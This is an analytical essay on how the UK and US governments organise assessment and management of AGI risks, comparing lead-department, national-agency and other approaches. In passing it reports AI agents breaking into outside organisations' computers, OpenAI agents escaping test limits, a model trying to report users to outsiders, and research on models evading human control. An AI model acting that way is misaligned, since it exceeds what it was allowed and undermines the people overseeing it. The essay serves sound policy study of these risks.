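# How governments should assess and manage the risks of AGI at national scale

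## What governments have to assess and manage

Governments prepare for national emergencies by listing what could seriously harm the country, making a ministry responsible for each danger, rehearsing the response, and deciding in advance who will take charge. Floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks have long been on these lists. Very capable AI is a recent addition, and the hardest case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

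The systems closest to that level are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, the best of them work as agents, planning and carrying out long jobs on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They find security holes in live government systems. Several have also broken into outside organisations' computers on their own, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026). People disagree about whether such models already count as AGI. The answer matters little for planning, because the dangers come with particular abilities, which arrive at different times.

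In US federal documents, the term "super intelligence" (SI) does not indicate whether a system is close to AGI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced that President Trump had ordered the government to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, so a federal document about "SI" may concern ordinary software.

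### Four classes of danger

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Planners now have in mind events like the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although that incident fell well short of loss of control.

The main worry about biological attack is that people without the training to make a weapon could learn how from a model. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a demonstration from October 2025. Microsoft researchers used openly available protein-design tools to redesign toxins such as ricin, and the variants got past the commercial software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Some of the fixes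 were still incomplete at the start of November. The tools were specialised biology software, so a government that tested only frontier models would have missed them.

AI can aid cyberattacks by raising an unskilled attacker to the level of a skilled one, or by carrying out much of the attack itself. The net effect is hard to judge because the same ability helps defenders. In two UK government pilots, frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses.

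Concentration of power differs from the other risks. The fear is that whoever controls the best AI, whether a company or a small group inside a government, gains power that nobody else can check. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as UK technology secretary, said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year earlier. Those figures measure market share, which is only a rough sign of political power.

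Official lists of AI risks mostly leave out concentration of power, which appears in ministers' speeches instead. When the UK renamed its testing institute in February 2025, Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, described its subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and how AI could undermine human control. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in October 2026, asked the president's science advisers for a report on nearly the same subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Part of the reason for the omission is probably that a government could itself be the one concentrating power, and a ministry can't easily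 take responsibility for a risk posed by its own government.

Job losses worry the public at least as much as any of these risks. Governments tend to treat them as a matter of economic policy, and the Super Intelligence Force is referring the subject to the Department of Labor, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

### Two roles and four jobs

The state's more familiar role is to protect the public against AI that companies build. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026) compared this role with factory inspection. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with four people for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a law needs an expert institution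 to enforce it. That seems right for AI, because an inspector who can't test a model has to rely mostly on the developer's paperwork.

Governments also use AI, and their own systems can do harm. A benefits office that stops someone's payments because of a model's faulty recommendation is using legal authority over a person who can't go to another provider. An intelligence agency that relies on a faulty model may not discover the fault for a long time, because few outsiders can inspect the agency's work. The same department may be responsible for both using AI and assessing its risks. In July 2026 the UK government gave the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, responsibility both for spreading AI through the civil service and for the institute that tests frontier models.

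Four jobs follow from these roles:

- Assess the risks. Officials have to decide which AI dangers deserve a plan, and roughly how likely and how bad each one is. The usual tool is a risk register, a government's list of national risks, each with a score for likelihood and impact.
- Test models and defences. The usual method is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model, a computer system or a plan fail.
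- Command in an emergency. Someone must have the authority to act when an AI system is doing damage, and everyone else has to know beforehand who that is.
- Oversee the government's own AI. The people who check it need enough independence that those who run the system cannot direct, defund or silence them.

Egan and colleagues instead identify three capacities that they think the US government lacks. Situational awareness is the ability to detect, analyse and understand what new AI can do. It covers both assessment and testing, and depends on developers sharing information and on officials who can interpret it. Incident response is the ability to contain and respond to a major AI incident, which is the job of command. Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when the evidence warrants it. It does not correspond to any single one of the four jobs, but without it assessment and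 testing would produce warnings that nobody acts on. Egan and colleagues present the three as a loop: knowledge of new abilities guides policy and planning, and the lessons of each incident feed back into both.

Egan and colleagues want the state to adopt AI for defence "rapidly, responsibly, and effectively", but none of their three capacities includes independent oversight of the government's own AI. They define all three in terms of AI's effects on the country. That is understandable in a report about American leadership and private developers, but a government that built only these capacities would still need a way to oversee its own AI.

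### Why ordinary risk management fits badly

Governments have very little of the data, in-house expertise and predictability for AI that they have for river floods. Flood planners have decades of gauge readings and engineers on staff, and they can expect water to behave next year much as it did last year.

A few companies hold most of the knowledge about AI. Government laboratories led the development of nuclear weapons, so the state understood what it had to control. Egan and colleagues describe AI, by contrast, as "a public problem in private hands". They report that four American companies expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, while the federal testing centre received between $10 million and $20 million. Officials learn about new models largely through voluntary agreements, and companies have weak incentives to keep sharing information. Anthropic drew criticism when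 it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model would sometimes try to report users' misconduct to outsiders, although later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government at all on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of the possible consequences for liability and regulation.

Neither governments nor companies can assess models properly alone, because each lacks knowledge the other has. Companies don't have the state's secret knowledge of weapons, which is why Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, to assess its models.

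Governments also have little past data to work from. The incidents of 2026 have begun to supply a record for hacking and for agents that misbehave, but planners still seem to have almost no incidents to count for biological attacks. Egan and colleagues concede that most early proposals for rules will rest on projections. In 2023 more than a thousand technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and Egan and colleagues think that such a pause would have sacrificed large benefits. But they also argue that governments can't wait for full evidence, since defences take time to build. Experts have not agreed on which risks should take priority either. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for UK policymakers, contrasts AI with climate science, where most experts agree on what the biggest risks are even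 when they disagree about what to do.

Governments also have to plan for AI capabilities advancing faster than experts expect. In 2022, a group of forecasters and domain experts put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3% and 8.6%. Google's system did it that July. Most virologists in one survey expected no model to outdo a top virology team until after 2030, but by 2025 OpenAI's o3 had matched leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These examples show that a careful estimate can miss badly within three years, though not that experts always guess too late, since Egan and colleagues chose both to argue for preparation. Kendall said in April 2026 that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At that rate, capabilities would double three times in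 the year after a risk assessment.

Finally, both the harm and the technology cross borders. Egan and colleagues observe that once frontier models show an ability, cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable models soon show it too, so a country that restrains its own developers gains little more than time. Narayan made the same point about openly distributed models. A country without frontier developers also has to secure access to the models before it can test them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's testers until the US government had tested them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* (2026). Narayan announced in October that Britain had secured access to the latest models after weeks of talks with Washington and the companies.

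Pandemics also cross borders, and hackers' methods also change quickly. AI differs because it presents all four difficulties at once, and the shortage of data makes it hard to tell how much the other three matter.

### Who does what in the UK and the US

Both governments reorganised in 2026, so many documents from before that summer use outdated names. The description of UK arrangements below follows the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

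In the UK:

- The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, has over a hundred technical experts, and now belongs to the Cabinet Office.
- The AI Taskforce, inside the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, drives overall AI strategy.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the state's authority on cyber defence.
- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) looks after science and emerging industries, part of the old remit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose functions the government split up in July.
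- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) covers telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.

In the US:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known as CAISI until autumn 2026, tests models for the Commerce Department. Its parent body, NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among its concerns.
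- The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy for a term of 120 days from 15 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in the chair.
- The White House science office and the National Cyber Director have reportedly co-managed CAISSI since the spring at the commerce secretary's invitation, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
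- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains playbooks for responding to cyber incidents.
- The Department of Energy supplies nuclear and other weapons expertise for model tests.
- The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would handle enforcement against companies, Clayton has said.

The two testing bodies have similar roles but unequal resources. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both depend on developers' goodwill for early access to models.

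### Where the views part

Five views compete over how a government should organise all this:

- Shared responsibility: each department should own the AI risks in its own field, while the centre of government coordinates and can step in.
- One national agency: AI risk is technical and general enough that a single expert body should lead on it.
- Voluntary cooperation: developers know their systems best, so the state should work with them by agreement and keep regulation light.
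- A state-run project: AGI is too dangerous to leave to private companies, and the government should build it or take direct charge of those who do.
- Strict limits on the state: a government with very capable AI is itself a serious danger, so law and independent institutions should restrict what it may build and use.

These can overlap. A country could have a national agency and strict limits on its own use of AI, for instance, and few people who favour shared responsibility object to voluntary testing. The real disagreements come down to four questions, one for each job:

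- Can a government rank AGI risks in advance, well enough to decide where money and attention go?
- Who should red-team the models, the government's own computer systems and the national plans: the developers, a state body or outsiders?
- Who should command in an AI emergency, when the damage may run through several ministries' territory within hours and the people who understand the system work for a company?
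- Can anyone independently oversee a government's own AI, including the part that it keeps secret?

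## The case for shared responsibility: departments own the risks, the centre coordinates

Supporters of shared responsibility argue that departments should manage the AI risks in their own sectors because they already work with the people who would repair the damage. For example, the engineers who restore power after a storm already work with the energy department, and they would also restore it if an AI-assisted attack brought down part of the electricity grid. A central agency of AI specialists might understand the attack better, but it wouldn't know how to restart a power station.

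Much the same holds for the other sectors that AI could damage. Hospitals answer to the health department, banks to the financial regulators, and the armed forces to the Ministry of Defence. Each of these bodies knows its field, has dealt with the organisations in it for years, and has legal powers over them. The UK Government (2025) defends this arrangement in its *Resilience Action Plan* for national emergencies, arguing that responsibility should sit with whoever best understands a risk and has the relationships and the means to deal with it.

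AI also tends to change the cause of a harm more than the remedy. The plan commits over £1 billion to a network of biosecurity centres, whose laboratories can help to identify dangerous pathogens whether or not the people who made them used an AI model. In June 2026 the government published a four-year strategy against cyberattacks on energy companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the 2025 plan. The energy department, the regulator Ofgem, the grid operator and the NCSC drew up the strategy, and much of that work should help even if the attackers don't use a frontier model. So for biological attacks and cyberattacks, the federated view would mostly require the government to add AI knowledge to departments that already have plans.

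Accountability is another reason for departments to own the risks. A secretary of state and the department's accounting officer (the top official, who answers for its spending) must account to Parliament for the department's performance, so a minister who will be blamed for a bad plan has some reason to read it beforehand.

### How the lead-department model works

The UK already runs its emergency planning this way. Responsibility passes through several layers:

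- **Owning the risk.** Every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public National Risk Register, belongs to one lead department. That department estimates how likely and how damaging the risk is, and panels of outside experts challenge the estimate.
- **Writing the plan.** The lead department plans for prevention, response and recovery. It also runs its own exercises and monitors whether it has the capabilities that the plan relies on.
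- **Coordinating from the centre.** The Cabinet Office scrutinises what departments can do, through a regular National Capabilities Assessment, and helps with risks that cut across several of them. Ministers take collective decisions in a subcommittee of the National Security Council.
- **Devolved governments.** Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control large parts of their own emergency planning. Wales keeps a classified register that adapts the UK assessment to Welsh conditions, and Scotland is developing its own risk assessment. Ministers from all four governments are supposed to meet twice a year.
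- **Local resilience forums.** In England these bring together the emergency services, councils and voluntary groups. They receive the national risk assessment and apply it to their own area, and local bodies handle most emergencies without any involvement from London.

The team at the centre is the COBR Directorate, named after the Cabinet Office briefing rooms where ministers meet in a crisis. The Cabinet Office formed it in 2025 by merging the directorate that worked on long-term resilience with the unit that managed crises. It monitors risks year-round, decides which ones need more preparation, develops contingency plans and coordinates the lead departments, which still own the risks.

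The government's plan for a national power outage shows how the work divides. The energy department would concentrate on getting the power back with the grid operator. The health and education departments would each deal with the effects in their own sector. The Cabinet Office would keep ministers informed, give them a structure for making decisions, and send an emergency alert telling people to turn on Radio 2 or Radio 4. Planning documents for the worst risks set out indicative thresholds at which the Cabinet Office takes the lead. (How such a handover would work in an AI emergency is a question about command, and a hard one.)

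After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked the department to take forward an expert-led review and draw lessons for the rest of government. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, was to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Giving the department charge of the review into the attack makes use of people who know the systems, but it also means the department could play down findings that embarrass it.

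Local planning may matter more for AI than it first seems. A resilience forum in Cumbria can't do anything about a misaligned model, but it can plan for hospitals without computers or a week without card payments, whatever the cause.

### Ord's three lines of defence

In a federated system, failures can go unnoticed if each department is the only one checking its own work. In *Three lines of defence*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a remedy borrowed from industry, in which one group owns the risks, a second oversees that work, and an independent group audits both. The Future of Humanity Institute (2021), the Oxford research centre where he worked, published a version as a working paper.

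Ord wanted eight small units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants, to own the extreme risks. They would cover AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, the government's own risk management, and international work. The AI unit would sit in what was then the business department, cost about £260,000 a year and have three people: a head, one person to coordinate with the rest of the department, and one to coordinate with the centre. That is very little given Ord's rough personal estimate of a one in ten chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century. Other units would also work on AI. The defence unit, for example, would make sure that nobody put AI systems into nuclear command and control.

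A new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks would oversee the units. The adviser would be the one person accountable for whether departments managed these risks properly, and would take over the National Security Risk Assessment. Ord stressed that the adviser needed strong support from ministers and the Cabinet Secretary, as well as considerable independence from politics. He also insisted that the units belong fully to their departments. If they became branches of the adviser's office, the departments would presumably stop thinking of the risks as their own.

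The auditor would be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, legally independent and able to raise its own money.

| Job | Ord's proposal | Yearly cost | Nearest UK equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the risks | Eight units inside departments | £2.08m | Lead departments, with AISI as the main source of AI expertise |
| Oversee the owners | Deputy National Security Adviser and an office of 11, including the adviser | £0.999m | COBR Directorate, plus a Treasury team for risk-management standards |
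| Audit both | Independent institute with a staff of 13 | £1.02m | Panels of outside experts, convened for the Cabinet Office |

Ord estimated that the three together would cost £4.12 million a year, slightly more than the sum of their separate costs. A further £4.14 million would let the adviser start making changes, bringing the total to £8.26 million. That is roughly the yearly budget of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, so money can't have been the main obstacle.

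The government has adopted parts of the idea without creating the bodies. It went far beyond Ord's unit of three on AI expertise when it built AISI. But a testing institute doesn't replace an official in the energy or health department who is responsible for AI risks there.

The adviser's job was split between two bodies. According to the UK Government's response to recommendations on risk planning, the COBR Directorate leads on the overall resilience system, while the Treasury's Risk Centre of Excellence took on a cross-government strategy for better risk management. Neither provides the single point of accountability for extreme risks that Ord thought essential. It's also hard to credit him with much of this arrangement, because the government's risk handbook already followed the industry-standard three-tier model.

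The UK has done least on independent audit. In 2025 the Government conceded that its system covered self-checking by departments and scrutiny by the Cabinet Office, and was only beginning to address the tier above them. Its response is a team that red-teams national plans and a programme of independent panels.

### Panels or an institute

The Cabinet Office instructs the UK Resilience Academy, the government's training body for emergency planners, to convene several panels a year. Each has a chair from outside government with expertise in the risk. The members read the plans, interview key officials, and send recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Over time, the panels are meant to cover the most significant risks in the classified assessment. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not yet launched the full programme when it reported on progress in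 mid-2026.

The panels have some advantages over Ord's institute. A panel on pandemics can consist entirely of pandemic experts, whereas the institute's 13 staff, some of them in support roles, would have to cover everything from solar storms to AI. Panels that work for the Cabinet Office may also have easier access to secret plans.

But they are less independent in the ways that count when the findings are unwelcome. The Cabinet Office commissions the panels and decides whether they continue. The plan promises to deliver their recommendations to officials, and makes no promise to publish them. An institute with its own legal standing and its own income could go on asking about a bad plan after everyone in government had grown tired of hearing about it. (Its income would raise a different worry. Ord suggested that philanthropists might pay part of the cost, and a government auditor that depends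 on a few donors has only exchanged one paymaster for another.)

The government's stated reason for preferring panels is not very convincing. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for an independent statutory body to assess how well prepared the country was, the government replied that it had to keep responsibility for delivering its plans and could not outsource that to an external body. But an external body can assess plans without taking responsibility for delivering them. The National Audit Office examines how departments spend money without running any of them, and the plan itself cites that office's work as a useful source of external scrutiny.

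### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The Inquiry's July 2024 report on preparedness went further than asking for an auditor. It rejected lead departments for "whole-system" emergencies, those that affect every part of government and society at once. The health department, which had led on pandemics, could plan for hospital beds but had no authority over schools, borders or the economy, and it had planned around influenza.

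Three of the Inquiry's recommendations concerned structure:

- Each of the four governments should simplify its committees, leaving one at Cabinet level, chaired by the leader or deputy leader, and one group of senior officials.
- The UK government should abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies, and the Cabinet Office should lead on preparing for them.
- The independent statutory body should advise on preparedness and assess it across the UK.

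The UK Government set up a single ministerial committee on resilience in July 2024, and in June 2025 it marked the Inquiry's recommendation for one as closed. The committee's chair is the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, who ranks a step below the chair the Inquiry had in mind.

The government compromised on lead departments. It kept one for every risk but wrote a leadership role for the Cabinet Office into its crisis manual, the Amber Book. The Cabinet Office now also co-chairs boards with the lead departments for several catastrophic risks. These boards meet more often than before and review each sector's plans in more depth.

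This is a real change, but it is weakest on preparation, which the Inquiry cared about most. The Inquiry complained that in the years before an emergency, nobody made the health department's plan fit with anyone else's. Under the revised arrangement, the Cabinet Office leads once a whole-system crisis begins, but until then it "supports" the department that owns the risk. If a plan is missing or poor, the Cabinet Office can push the department and escalate the problem to ministers, but the department is still at fault and still has to do the work.

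It is too early to tell whether that is enough. The government has since held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, which brought departments, devolved governments and local forums together over three main days. The government aims to publish a full report in winter 2026. Even a good result would only show that the arrangement works for a pandemic, an emergency that people have recently spent several years thinking about.

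The Inquiry's reasoning applies to some AI risks but not others. A faulty diagnostic model in hospitals is a health problem, and the Inquiry's report gives no reason to take it away from the health department. But a serious loss of control could affect power, payments and communications at the same time, and it has no obvious lead department, whereas pandemics had the health department. If the lead-department model was wrong for pandemics, it looks even less suitable for loss of control.

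### Who owns loss of control?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank that works on extreme risks, examined who in government owns the risk of losing control of AI in a February 2026 paper. Two written answers to Parliament in the following weeks suggest that ministers had only a partial answer.

Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, he did not commit to including them. He said that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept a separate AI risk register, which included such scenarios.

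The label affects how the government prepares for a risk. The lead-department system exists for acute risks, the sudden events that may need an emergency response. The government handles chronic risks mainly through long-term strategy and policy, which suits the slow effects of AI on jobs or public trust. But a loss of control might unfold over a weekend. In the scheme Jarvis described, the scenario was on one department's list, but nothing in the answer indicated that anyone had to write an emergency plan for it. The classified assessment may contain more than the public one.

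An MP also asked what mechanisms coordinated preparation across government for loss of control. Narayan's (2026) reply, also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's research into whether models could evade human control and a programme funding up to £27 million of work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Both are worthwhile, but neither is a mechanism for coordinating departments. He may have chosen not to describe a mechanism that existed, but the simpler explanation is that there was little to describe.

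The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 left the future of its AI risk register unclear. The *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet does not mention the register or name a lead department for AI risk. By September, Narayan was minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. A House of Commons committee addressed him in both roles in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter asking about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits that summer. On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

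In practice, the Cabinet Office appears to own the risk. It has the strategy and the experts, and will soon have a committee under the Prime Minister. This arrangement is close to what the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted for whole-system emergencies, although the government seems to have arrived at it more by reorganising for growth and public services than by deciding who should plan for loss of control. The government still has not said publicly that one department must write the plan and answer for it.

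Making the Cabinet Office the owner of loss-of-control risk would give one department all the jobs that Ord wanted to keep apart. It already leads on spreading AI through the civil service, scrutinises other departments' emergency plans, and commissions the panels that are supposed to provide independent challenge. Different teams would do these jobs, and the National Audit Office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee could still scrutinise them from outside. But a panel reviewing the plan for loss of control would be reporting on the department that commissioned it.

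Ownership can also be short-lived. In December 2025 Starmer (2025), then Prime Minister, moved responsibility for severe space weather from the energy department to DSIT, expecting the change to improve efficiency. Seven months later DSIT was being wound up and the risk needed its third owner in a year. Such disruption could matter more for AI, because the models may change in the few months a team loses to a reorganisation, while space weather stays the same.

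### Keeping the model and strengthening the centre

The government wants to keep lead departments and strengthen the centre. Ord similarly wanted both better-staffed departments and a more powerful adviser above them.

The best argument for shared responsibility is that the response to even a whole-system emergency consists mostly of work in particular sectors. In a national power outage, the Cabinet Office doesn't restart the grid or keep hospital generators running. If it owned the plan, it would still have to get most of the content from the departments, and they might put less effort into a plan that was no longer theirs.

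Reorganising is also disruptive. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, criticised the decision to break up DSIT. The department had struggled for influence and had trouble absorbing the digital government teams. It had finally overcome these problems when the upheaval began again, and the Institute expected more uncertainty and a loss of focus. The warning is about DSIT, but a proposal to replace lead departments altogether would face the same problem on a larger scale.

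The centre can also grow stronger without taking ownership of risks away from departments. Under the 2025 plan, departments must explain in their annual reports how they are managing their risks. In 2026 the government red-teamed its assessment of all 23 of its emergency response capabilities for the first time. A new statement of what it expects from lead departments was due in autumn 2026. Modest measures like these would probably have exposed the gaps in the pandemic plan.

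They would help less with AI, for two reasons. First, a stronger centre still needs to know when to step in. A power cut is obvious, but the first signs of a loss of control might appear in a developer's internal logs or in one of AISI's tests, far from any sector that a department watches. Second, the centre has a patchy view of AI inside government. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to log the risks of their own AI systems and share them with central teams, but careless departments are free to ignore it.

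The other reason is that the federated view relies on departments already having legal powers. They have them over hospitals, banks and energy companies, but not in the same way over developers of frontier models. A CLTR report of September 2025 found that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services, bring data centres under them, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would strengthen departments' powers in their own sectors, but it doesn't appear to let them make a developer shut down a model. The government has so far promised only to review whether its own services should come under the new rules.

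These problems do not justify taking responsibility for AI-enabled cyberattacks on the grid away from the energy department. Shared responsibility works worst for loss of control, but the Prime Minister's committee could quickly improve this by naming a lead department for that risk. If it names the Cabinet Office, another body will have to audit the plan.

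## The case for one national AI security agency

The department that restores the grid after an AI-enabled attack usually has no clear power to make a developer hand over a model for testing or to delay its release. Supporters of a single national agency therefore want the legislature to create one expert body to take charge of the risks that come from the models themselves, while the energy department would still handle power cuts.

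Most of the detailed proposals are American. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) responds to an emergency export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide for 18 days that June. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants Congress to create a security review agency for frontier models. Its technical core would be CAISI, the Commerce Department testing centre that became CAISSI that autumn.

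*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an earlier memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes enlarging the same centre into "CAISI+". *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concentrates on examining developers. It leaves open whether one body or several should do this, so it is better evidence for a strong regulator than for a single one.

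### Why put it all in one place

Few people can test a frontier model well, and AI companies compete for them. A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes an agency with 80 to 150 technical staff, special hiring rules and better pay. Some tests also require a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model. A government that holds these weights needs a computing centre that can withstand attacks by foreign states. The centre could be small (the memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips), but nobody has yet built one that secure. Setting up the agency would cost $155–275 million. Separate agencies for energy, health and defence would be wasteful, and there probably aren't enough qualified people to staff them.

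Companies would also know what to expect. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank paper, argues that arbitrary decisions slow innovation and that politicised ones may let more dangerous models onto the market. Rasser argues that a developer can plan for a 30-day review, much of which would run alongside its own red-teaming, but not for a shutdown that cuts off every customer overnight. He also expects certification to help American companies sell abroad, as FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services, helped them sell to federal agencies. That comparison is weaker, because foreign buyers may not trust an American security agency as much as federal agencies trusted their own government's approval.

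The argument for a statute is partly legal. Rasser treats creating a body to evaluate models and giving someone authority to act on its findings as separate tasks, and he wants Congress to do both. Otherwise officials will keep relying on laws written for other purposes, and courts may reject that use. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. The ruling relied largely on the principle that the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of major importance, and a judge could apply the same reasoning to AI.

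Rasser's most useful idea is a ladder of remedies:

- For a narrow jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's safeguards), the developer patches the model and monitors it.
- If the model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer may release it on conditions, with narrower access and fuller logs.
- If people can bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency temporarily restricts access until the developer has fixed the problem.
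- For an acute threat to national security, the agency issues an emergency order, starts a classified review and brings in other departments.

The agency and the developer will often disagree about which rung applies, particularly in the middle of the ladder. The ladder also depends on the developer still controlling the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't patch the copies or limit access to them.

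### What each agency could demand and forbid

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June as a blueprint for federal law, would also strengthen CAISI, but with much weaker powers over developers.

| Design | What it could demand | What it could forbid | Who appoints and funds it | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | A 30-day review before release, with outside validation | Release or access, for a limited time and in proportion to the threat | Leaders serve fixed, staggered terms (he doesn't say who picks them); Congress pays, without industry fees | The courts |
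| Federation of American Scientists | Nothing by law; developers cooperate by agreement | Nothing | It stays in the Commerce Department; Congress pays $67–155 million a year | The president, who decides what to do about its warnings |
| ARI | Safety frameworks, examinations, incident reports and regular filings | Development, internal use or release, by emergency order | Only senior officials in offices named by statute may issue orders; dedicated public funding | The courts |
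| OpenAI | An evaluation before public release | Nothing | The director reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official; Congress pays | The developer, which decides on release |

Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government. When faced with a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to review the claim and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

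The agency proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would have extensive access to the White House but no new power over companies. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could add assessments to the President's Daily Brief and convene emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. The memo recommends only that the White House study whether the agency needs the authority to issue subpoenas, a right of access to models or oversight of computing power. Without such powers, the agency's warnings would depend on what developers choose to share, a serious weakness in a body meant to warn the president about those developers' products.

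ARI's regulator would know much more. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. Government examiners would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private examiners might later help check compliance, but only the government would ever judge whether the framework is good enough. The minimum standard could rise over time but could never reduce the public's margin of safety.

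ARI's plan also addresses AI that does AI research. If that work speeds up sharply, new abilities could arrive faster than any regulator can revise its standards. Developers would therefore file confidential quarterly reports, modeled on the financial reports of listed companies. The reports would include figures such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the results a person had examined. A developer that discovered a material change between reports would have four business days to disclose it.

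Three months is a long time in this field, so the four-day notice would probably matter more than the quarterly report. But the company would be the first to judge whether a change was material, and the regulator would still have to write the rules for measuring such changes.

An emergency order under ARI's plan could halt training as well as release. It would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

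### A compulsory test without a veto

Khan (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The paper has the same title as OpenAI's blueprint because it reprints the text and comments on each provision. Khan published it on 18 June, before Rasser's and ARI's proposals appeared, and left Anthropic's rival framework for a later paper.

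Under OpenAI's plan, once CAISI had the expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a government evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

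Khan argues that an evaluator who can't withhold permission is only a well-funded government red team with a duty to publish. A developer that rejected its findings would face bad publicity and perhaps liability after an accident. She thinks that is workable for most harms but fails for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack or a loss of control.

The deadline makes matters worse because CAISI is more likely to miss it when several developers finish models in the same month, and more models are then released without a completed evaluation. Khan would either give the centre enough funding to keep pace or allow it a limited extension when it runs late.

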